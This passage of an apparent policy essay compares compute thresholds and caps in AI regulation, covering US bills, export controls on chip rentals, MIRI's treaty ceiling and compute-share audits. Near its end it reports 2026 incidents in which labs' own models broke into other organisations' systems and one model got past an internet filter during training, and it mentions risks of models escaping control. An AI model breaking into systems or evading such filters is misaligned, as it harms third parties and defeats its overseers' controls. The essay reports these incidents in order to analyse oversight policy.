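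Revenue alone is a poor financial test for deciding which developers a law should cover. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the federal bills, objects that the draft of the Great American AI Act would have let a well-funded laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations. The draft's successor, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, has three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must meet transparency requirements and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also have a safety framework, register and undergo an annual audit. If its revenue reaches $5 billion and its AI development spending reaches $10 billion, it must retain a licensed outside body for continuous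 assessment. The commentary expects roughly five companies to reach that tier.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model's deployment, internal use or training. Such an order could stop a developer, but an official would have to decide that there was an emergency, because crossing 10^26 would not trigger one.

A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes nearer to a cap. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and would face steep daily fines for refusing. A developer could train such a model without permission but could not sell it until it had complied. The Secretary of Energy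 could propose a different number, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. Neither bill is law.

### Choosing whom to cover

The American laws and bills combine compute with money because each is a flawed test of who needs watching. The California Report, which the governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, sorts possible tests into four groups, based on the developer (such as its size), the cost of building the model, the model's properties (such as its evaluation results), and the model's impact (such as its number of users). The report considers compute the most attractive cost measure for now but recommends combining it with other metrics for most purposes. It is sceptical of general tests of company size, because a young AI company with few employees can build a very capable model, while a large company in another industry may only be starting to use AI.

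Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan take nearly the opposite view in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They would regulate large developers as organisations instead of targeting individual models. They argue that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, so the size of any single training run is a less reliable guide to what the finished system can do. This is a good argument against relying on compute alone, but a weaker one against using compute to find the organisations, since a company that trains nothing large is unlikely to be one of the developers they have in mind.

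LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote in comments on a draft of the California Report that updating is perhaps the most important part of an AI policy. A fixed number can end up covering models now known to be manageable, missing smaller models that have become dangerous, or both. LawAI expects this to happen by default, so the choice of who may change the number matters nearly as much as the number itself.

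### David Sacks and the start-ups

A sharp public dispute about a compute number began in October 2026, when Anthropic's draft of a federal AI safety bill became public. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* cites a Politico report that the company had been showing the draft to legislators. The blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft put the company's existing policy framework into legislative language, and that the company had shared it with a few congressional offices.

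David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on X the next day, first asking whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft classifies models trained with more than that as frontier systems. Sacks accepted that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but he thought that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he argued that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, and that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

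He is right that the compute figure is low. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a 10^25 run costs about $7 million, which many funded start-ups could afford. But a developer may also have to meet a financial test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the June framework on which Anthropic based its draft. Under that framework, the rules cover a developer only if it meets a compute test by training very large models and also has annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion.

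The table applies those tests, with 10^25 FLOP as the compute figure, to four invented companies.

| Company | Largest training run | Annual AI revenue | Annual AI research spending | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small start-up | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $60 million | $300 million | No |
| Laboratory with no product | 10^26 FLOP | None | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| Software company with a small model | 10^24 FLOP | $900 million | $200 million | No |
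| Successful start-up | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $600 million | $400 million | Yes |

If the draft keeps the framework's tests, most of the companies Sacks says he is worried about will be exempt. A billion dollars a year would pay for more than 140 training runs at Heim and Koessler's price. As the second row shows, the spending test is useful because it covers a rich laboratory without revenue, which the Great American AI Act's draft would have missed.

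His word "eventually" is still partly justified, as the last row shows. Training keeps getting cheaper, so over time almost any company that trains its own model will pass 10^25. Coverage will then depend only on the money tests. A software company that sells AI features can reach $500 million in AI revenue without being near the frontier, and more will as AI spreads through ordinary products. Raising the compute figure to 10^26 would exempt the company in the last row and still cover the laboratory in the second. The argument about 10^25 therefore matters mainly for companies with a lot of AI revenue and mid-sized models, a much smaller group than most of Silicon Valley.

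The draft probably keeps those tests, since an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters, according to CNA, that the draft represents the framework's proposals. But Baker Botts attributes the money tests to the framework and not to the bill, and a law can change a good deal between a policy paper and its final text. If the money tests were dropped, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

Both sides have interests in the outcome. Sacks invests in technology companies, and Anthropic is among the large laboratories that can most easily afford to comply. Their quarrel predates the bill. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that in October 2025 Sacks accused the company of using fear to obtain regulation that hurts start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could benefit the whole industry.

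The same objection is stronger against the EU Act, which sets its threshold at 10^25 operations with no revenue or spending test. A start-up that exceeds the threshold in Europe has to notify the Commission and then either accept the duties or argue that it should be exempt.

Even if Anthropic's draft became law, its compute number wouldn't limit anyone's training. Developers above that number would have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to outside evaluators. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of great harm, which the draft defines as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The harm thresholds are numbers too, but someone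 would have to use judgement to estimate the harm each model could do. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Quotas for chips abroad

Under export controls, by contrast, exceeding the limit without permission is illegal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs them, measures chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP). This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits it uses to store each number. Multiplying by bits offsets the speed a chip can gain by using shorter, less precise numbers. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, so its TPP is the same.

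BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the most ambitious attempt to cap compute by number. The Biden administration published it in its last week. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Close allies were largely exempt, while countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, faced a presumption of refusal. Most other countries each got a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for the years up to 2027.

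Two further limits applied to particular companies. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that a single recipient could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without using up a quota. Large cloud companies could obtain one authorisation to build data centres in many countries if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the US and allied countries and put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. That condition would have bound some of the world's biggest owners of compute, but it limited where they could put their chips, not how many they could have in total.

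The quotas were never enforced, so whether they would have worked is unknown. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls*, 2026). The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. In March 2026 the administration floated a replacement with tiers of conditions based on the number of chips, but the rule it issued in November has no such tiers.

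BIS also has a quota tied to domestic sales. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began reviewing applications case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions to protect American supply. One is that the total computing power of a product's exports to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers. Unlike a fixed quota, this limit rises as American sales grow. An exporter that meets the conditions must still pass the case-by-case review.

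### What "for an entity" meant

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips found they could rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how. In October 2023 BIS barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS did not say whether a chip in a Malaysian data centre was "for" a Chinese company that only used it over the internet. Many firms assumed it wasn't, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

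In November 2026 BIS announced that the phrase had always covered such rentals. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that a chip is "for" a company if that company is its exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it takes more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken the rule under this reading to report themselves.

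This is a small test of vague wording applied to compute. The phrase let BIS apply its rules to an arrangement it had not spelled out, much as Britain's financial regulator was able to act on Citigroup's bond trades. But for three years the phrase did little to restrain the companies, which read it as suited them and learned the official meaning only after they had built the data centres. BIS is partly to blame, because it had advised in other contexts that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. An unenforced number, like the quotas in the Diffusion Rule, would not have restrained the companies either.

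### A licence to rent out 760 chips

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, adds a threshold of 12 million TPP. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it provides, or will provide, more computing power than this to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the rule as RIN 0694-AK50 and gives its effective date as 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027.

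Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reassures data centre operators in allied countries that the rule does not ban American chips. The rule is still a cap in the sense used here, because going above the number requires permission.

Converting it into chips takes one division:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750. To see what a customer could train with that much capacity, divide the TPP by 16 bits, which gives a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips deliver 3 × 10^17, and a 10^25 FLOP run takes

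10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 386 days

If the customer could do all its training with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, training would take about half as long. A run of 10^27 FLOP, which Sacks gives as the frontier, would take more than a century at 16 bits. A Chinese developer could therefore use capacity within the cap to run experiments, fine-tune models and serve a modest number of users, but not to train a competitive frontier model.

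This cap is far stricter than any limit American developers face. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, about 2,300 times the cap. The cap is also less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let a single recipient import each year without a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) predicts that more companies will need licences as a result.

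According to WilmerHale, BIS applies the rule's capacity limit to the total access that all covered companies receive at one data centre. Three Chinese customers with 300 H100s each would together take a data centre over the limit, though none would come near it alone. BIS also counts "linked data centres" together if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole.

The number applies to chips already installed. If a data centre's owner starts renting more than 12 million TPP to covered customers, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its authorisation. Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to such customers must get a licence within 90 days to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant", though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the same 12 million. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, the software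 that suggests products or videos. An inspector applying that exemption has to know what the chips are used for as well as how many there are.

Suppliers and data centres do most of the checking. An exporter has to obtain information about the data centre's customers and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, which gives exporters a strong reason to ask. But this doesn't let BIS measure how the chips are used, and a customer that hides its ownership well enough could still get past an honest supplier.

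There is also some doubt about whether BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale points out that the agency supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended its authority to cloud services, and that Congress has not passed it. A data centre operator outside the US that loses its Chinese customers has a reason to challenge the rule, and the number will limit nobody if a court decides that the agency had no power to set it.

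Splitting the work between sites is the most obvious way round the cap. Ten data centres could each rent out 700 H100s, and together those chips could complete a 10^25 run in about six weeks. But to train one model, the sites would have to exchange data constantly, which would probably make them linked. Ten separate projects that didn't need to share anything would be much harder to add together, so the cap should restrict a single large training run more effectively than the same amount of compute spread over many small jobs.

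## How would a hard cap on AI compute work?

The American cap on rented chips applies only to customers from China and a few other countries, but researchers have also drafted caps that would apply to OpenAI, Google and the other large developers. One design limits the number of operations in any single training run, which rules out the largest runs. Another limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into capabilities research, which is work that makes AI systems more capable. Under this second cap, a company could still train a very large model, but it would have less compute for the preceding experiments and would take longer.

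### A ceiling on single training runs

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a draft treaty under which states would ban training above an agreed amount of compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with extinction risks from AI, proposed a much more detailed agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to do it safely. They think this could take decades, and accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

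Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring, so 10^22 FLOP would be the cap on unapproved runs.

The draft leaves existing models in use, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. A developer that already had a 10^27 FLOP model could keep selling it, while a newcomer could train with at most a thousandth as much compute. Scher and colleagues accept many drawbacks of their plan, including the loss of the American lead in AI, but the freeze would also protect the leading companies from new competitors.

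The coalition also has to stop people from carrying out large runs in secret. The draft therefore forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The figure makes sense in light of the ceiling on runs. At the 50 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, 16 H100s perform

16 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second

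and a run at the ceiling takes them

10^24 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) ≈ 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

In a post explaining the numbers, MIRI gives 730 days instead. That matches chips running at twice the speed, which an H100 can reach with 8-bit numbers. At either speed, a secret run on a cluster of the permitted size would take years, and MIRI thinks a run that long might be discovered. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would finish the same run in a little over three weeks.

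The limit of 16 chips protects the ban much better than it protects the approval requirement. A cluster of that size would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, so a developer could complete a run that needed approval without owning enough chips to need monitoring. MIRI also concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s, so states would probably struggle to check each other's compliance with a cap this low.

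### Why 10^24?

MIRI would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but it settles for limiting compute because testing a dangerous model after it is built may be too late to contain it. But nobody knows how much compute it takes to build a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself.

The scaling laws that developers use to plan large training runs don't help much here. They predict only a model's error, and someone would still have to work out what a given error means for, say, the model's ability to design a weapon. They also hold algorithms and the quality of training data fixed, though both are improving quickly.

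MIRI concludes that the world should be cautious and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. When it wrote, it didn't think the leading models were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thought they might be close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI therefore set the ceiling a little below the compute used to train two models near the frontier in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP).

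The ceiling also has to allow for delay. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the start of the agreement would produce a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI wrote. This range includes both models above, so a ceiling that looked lower than the 2025 frontier would allow new models about as good as those two by the time it applied.

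A reader of MIRI's post sympathised with the proposal but objected that the ceiling is far below the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26. The reader warned that politicians might reject it as extreme, since their laws don't yet treat such models as frontier models, and suggested that legislators had chosen their numbers for political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI agreed with that suggestion and said its post had concentrated on the safety analysis.

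The reply is fair up to a point, but the gap is wider than the difference in numbers. MIRI would forbid training at a tenth of the level where the EU only starts to ask for notification and testing. According to MIRI, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so this cap also falls outside the exception Heim and Koessler allow for numbers that affect only a few very rich companies. A run of 10^22 FLOP would cost about a hundredth of that, or $10,000, so many university researchers would need the coalition's permission to train a model.

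MIRI's safety analysis also supports a low cap, but not 10^24 in particular. If nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, that number could be far too low or still too high, and MIRI itself calls the choice a gamble. The argument depends on how bad each mistake would be. Someone who thinks too high a cap could kill everyone will accept losing many harmless models, while someone who thinks the chance of that is tiny will see the cap as a ban on million-dollar projects with no evidence against any of them.

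A cap can't be set lower than governments can enforce. Another comment on the post points out that if 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, a single H100 could train it in 27 hours, and no government could realistically prevent that. A cap on training runs can only work if dangerous models need much more compute than ordinary people own.

People also disagree about what to count toward the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, argues that ambiguities in how developers count compute create loopholes in laws that depend on the count. These loopholes matter more under a cap, because a developer that undercounts can train a model the law forbids.

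### The research ban behind the number

A compute cap alone would slow AI progress but not stop it, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same 10^24 operations. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. The coalition would then eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

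Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of average progress. Governments might have little warning of the next such invention.

The draft therefore bans research as well. It prohibits work that advances AI towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify, but allows narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say they don't like restricting research but see no other way to keep the ceiling effective.

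A cap that looks purely numerical therefore depends on a standard. Suppose an engineer finds a way to train the vision system of a self-driving car with half the compute, and the method would work just as well on a language model. Somebody has to judge whether that is a safe application or a step towards superintelligence, and counting operations doesn't help them decide. For runs that need approval, the coalition could use a list of permitted methods known before the agreement began. An inspector can check a run against a list fairly mechanically. But no list could cover everything a researcher might think of or write down, so somebody would still have to judge research outside those runs.

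### When should a cap end?

Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several conditions for lifting it, none of them numerical. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would need a record of success over several years. Experts would have to agree that its methods work for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored development project.

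Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) is the most detailed study of this question. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on training compute, and that the main penalty for breaking it is damage to a country's reputation. The limit would rise in steps as conditions are met. Finke looked at earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that sets out criteria for ending the whole agreement because it has achieved its purpose. Most deal only with a country that wants to leave early.

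A good condition should track whether the danger has passed, and everyone should be able to tell whether it has been met. States also want some freedom to leave if they change their minds. Finke rates possible conditions on these three criteria and on their record in earlier treaties. The ratings are Finke's own qualitative judgements.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty |
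|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

The choice between a number and a standard also applies to when the cap should end. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. "Enough progress in safety and preparedness" addresses that concern directly, but someone has to judge whether it has been met. The signatories could appoint a council of experts, but a government that weighs the risks of unemployment and extinction differently from the council might not accept its decision.

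They could also try to make the judgement more precise. Finke suggests requiring a capable AI system that produces nothing harmful even when well-paid testers try to make it. In the test that inspired this idea, the testers had about 3,000 hours in total, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. A precise test can therefore give the wrong answer, which in this case would have raised the limit too early.

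An absence of accidents is even weaker evidence, because small models might cause no disasters under a cap even if larger ones would without it. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose.

Finke proposes postponing the decision. The cap would start at once and last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing it. If the signatories couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, the signatories would have time to respond before it caught up. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic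 chance of catching up.

This plan gives a lot of power to whichever signatory most wants to resume development. An extension needs agreement, so a country that refuses both the proposed conditions and the extra two years can let the cap run out. Five years may also be too short. Scher and colleagues think a pause of that length could reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race but might not be enough. But under Finke's version, governments commit to much less at the start, and they are more likely to sign something they know they can leave.

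### A cap on the share of compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a different kind of cap, which AI companies could begin to adopt without a treaty. It would limit how much of its compute each company uses for capabilities research, and let the company use the rest to serve customers or make AI safer. Nobody outside a company can currently see how it divides its compute, so most of the proposal is about making that visible through what they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures.

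A company would start by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record how many chip-hours the job used, on which type of chip, when and for whom. A research job's entry would also link to its code and data, and to any further jobs or AI agents it started. For a customer's request, the log would include the model used and whether the company later trained on the answer. It would also include the text of the exchange, unless the company had agreed with the customer not to retain it.

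The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into those that count as capabilities research and those that don't. People and AI systems would share the sorting. Chips that were switched off, broken or not yet in service would count as idle.

The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen illustrate what a company might report with and without a shift away from capabilities research.

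| Use of compute | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that watches for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Work for customers counts towards capabilities if the company later trains on it, which brings the two capabilities totals to 66 and 20 per cent. These figures are hypothetical. A real company might start from a lower figure, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between inference and all research and development.

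Finally, an outside auditor would check each disclosure. The disclosure would explain how the company reached its figures, estimate the error and list anything the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had *not* counted as capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be selected.

Sampling of this kind can be quite effective at detecting mislabelled compute. Suppose a tenth of the compute labelled as harmless went to capabilities research. The chance that all 30 sampled projects were correctly labelled would be 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. If only a fiftieth were mislabelled, the chance would be about 55 per cent, but with 26 disclosures a year, a mislabelled project would almost certainly appear eventually. Readers of the sample would still have to recognise the mislabelled project, which requires an honest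 description of it and a clear idea of what counts as capabilities research.

Dean and Larsen think that determined cheating would defeat their basic procedure. They worry most about work done on computers outside the company's logs and about capabilities research under another label. They claim that, with further safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to mislead them. This figure is their own and has not been validated, and its importance also depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of the company's total compute, a company reporting 15 per cent might really be at 21, but if it is a percentage of the reported share, the error would be less than one percentage point.

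Dean and Larsen also want false reports to have consequences. Companies could first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in their financial reports, where misleading investors can be very expensive. They expect that chief executives would then check their own staff's figures more carefully. People inside a company could still conspire without its leaders' knowledge.

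### What counts as capabilities research?

Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition of capabilities research and that there are many edge cases. Their working definition covers compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the same work also makes AI safer. But they describe other research as having "minimal" side effects on capabilities, so a project with a small effect could fit either description.

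Suppose a cap limits capabilities research to 15 per cent of a company's compute, and one company uses all of that for work that is plainly capabilities research, such as training its next model. It uses another 10 per cent for tools that help researchers see what is happening inside a model. Its safety team uses the tools to look for signs of deception, and its training team uses them to find out why a run is going badly. The company is within the cap if the tools don't count as capabilities research. If they do, it is at 25 per cent and must cut compute for either the tools or its next model.

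Even if the auditor measured every chip-hour perfectly, they might still not know whether the company had complied. An error of 6 per cent can only be measured against a correct answer, but here there are two possible answers, which differ by 10 percentage points even if nobody makes a mistake.

For a company with a million H100-equivalents, the disputed tenth is 100,000 chips. At about $1.25 per chip-hour, the rental price implied by Heim and Koessler's estimate, these would cost roughly $1.1 billion a year. With that much money at stake, the company will hire people to argue that its projects are safety research.

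Dean and Larsen say the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't make large capabilities gains with compute from outside the capabilities category. This is a reasonable test of whether the policy works, but an auditor would still have to judge what counts as "large". Taking the broad definition literally would make the auditor's job easier, because any doubtful project would count as capabilities research. But it would also discourage safety research that happens to improve capabilities, and in *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities work.

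The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published Dean and Larsen's proposal on its blog. In this earlier piece, it tried to avoid the problem by setting minimum shares for other uses. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. Auditors would decide what counted as safety research by checking whether the company had published its code and results. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would therefore pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try.

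Checking whether a company has published its research is much easier than checking whether the research makes AI more capable. But companies would keep their best models and methods out of any research they had to publish, and safety research is less useful when it is done on older systems. The project suggests allowing some exceptions and starting at about 5 per cent, which is low enough to be acceptable even if all of it went into capabilities.

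The group would prefer a principle-based system if governments could run it well. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's plans, and a company with a good safety case could move faster. A fixed share of compute gains most of its extra time early, when AI systems are less capable, but that time would be worth more later. The group still sees an advantage in compute shares, because assessors' judgements are easier to distort and the distortion is harder to prove. That advantage shrinks if an auditor has to judge what counts towards the share.

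### How much would a 15 per cent cap slow things down?

In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast, by about a year. The estimate is rough and unvalidated, and they say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control. They would use the year to negotiate something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

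A year may be enough time to go from 66 to 15 per cent, even though the cut leaves a company with less than a quarter of its former research compute. This is partly because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out about limits on American companies in general. Losing three-quarters of the compute therefore reduces a company's progress by much less than three-quarters.

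A cap on the share also gets weaker as companies grow. If a company doubled its total compute every year, then after a little over two years it would be using as much compute for capabilities research as it did before the cap. For the largest users, 15 per cent is already a lot. On Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025, it would give OpenAI about 260,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 90 days if those chips did nothing else. That run would use a thousand times as much compute as MIRI's ceiling allows.

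If only American companies accepted a cap, Chinese developers might overtake them. ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind, less than the length of a one-year delay, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without what Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on compute would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take about a year if American development halted completely. Dean and Larsen's plan is meant to gain a year, and a six-month lead would run out halfway through it.

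A government could also wait before imposing a cap. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Companies would have incentives to shift resources to other work only after exceeding a threshold. This avoids the burden of a standing cap while the danger is still hypothetical. But somebody must notice in time that a threshold has been exceeded, and research that has started to speed itself up may leave little time between the warning and the harm.

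### What happens when a cap breaks?

A cap can make the eventual danger worse if it limits the use of chips but not their accumulation. The unused capacity for progress that builds up is called an overhang. Suppose states kept to MIRI's ceiling for several years while companies continued buying chips to serve customers. If the agreement then collapsed, anyone with a million H100-equivalents in one place could complete a 10^27 run in a little over three weeks. Without a cap, developers would have reached that size through a series of smaller models, giving other people time to find out what each one could do.

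The overhang under a 15 per cent share would be smaller. A company that returned to 66 per cent would have 4.4 times as much compute for capabilities research overnight, compared with a thousandfold jump in the size of the largest permitted run under MIRI's ceiling. But companies can save up more than chips. The AI Futures Project notes that a company under a pause might produce training data early and keep it for later.

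The project compares idle compute to "dry tinder" and warns that it could cause a very fast takeoff once an international agreement ended. For such agreements, it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that suggests the parties would risk losing their chips if the deal broke down. It considers this less important for a cap within one country, which would be shorter and leave less time for idle compute to build up. That is plausible for a cap of a year or two, but if chips keep arriving at the present rate, even a short cap could end with far more of them than it began with.

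Scher and colleagues considered a stricter agreement that would dismantle existing chips and the factories that supply them. A country that broke it might need ten years or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they rely on inspections and the threat of enforcement to prevent a sudden breakout. Keeping the chips makes the cap much easier to live with but leaves the overhang in place.

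Raising the limit gradually, as Finke suggests, would let developers use up the overhang in stages. This works if the cap ends as planned, but not if a government withdraws with four months' notice or none.

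## Have broad standards held back any AI developer?

No government has capped the compute that the largest American developers use in the United States, so any restraint there has been voluntary. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or postponed some of their training, though neither was following a numerical limit. Both had published safety policies that rest on broad standards, such as having adequate safeguards, so their delays are the closest thing there is to a test of whether such a standard can restrain a large user of compute.

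A delay is evidence that a standard held a company back only if the standard came first and the company would otherwise have carried on. If a company stops just after one of its systems has broken into someone else's, it might have stopped because of the break-in even without a written policy.

| Delay in 2026 | What came before it | Compute use affected | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | A written danger level for hacking, and an attack by its own models | Its largest planned training run and some other training | Two weeks or more |
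| OpenAI, September | A model that got past an internet filter during training | Training and tool use with its most capable models | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by its models at three organisations | Its riskier training exercises | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | The start of its next large training run | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | No incident, according to the company | Use of a new model in research on its successors | 14 days per model |

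In all five cases the company itself judged when to stop and when to start again.

### Pauses after break-ins

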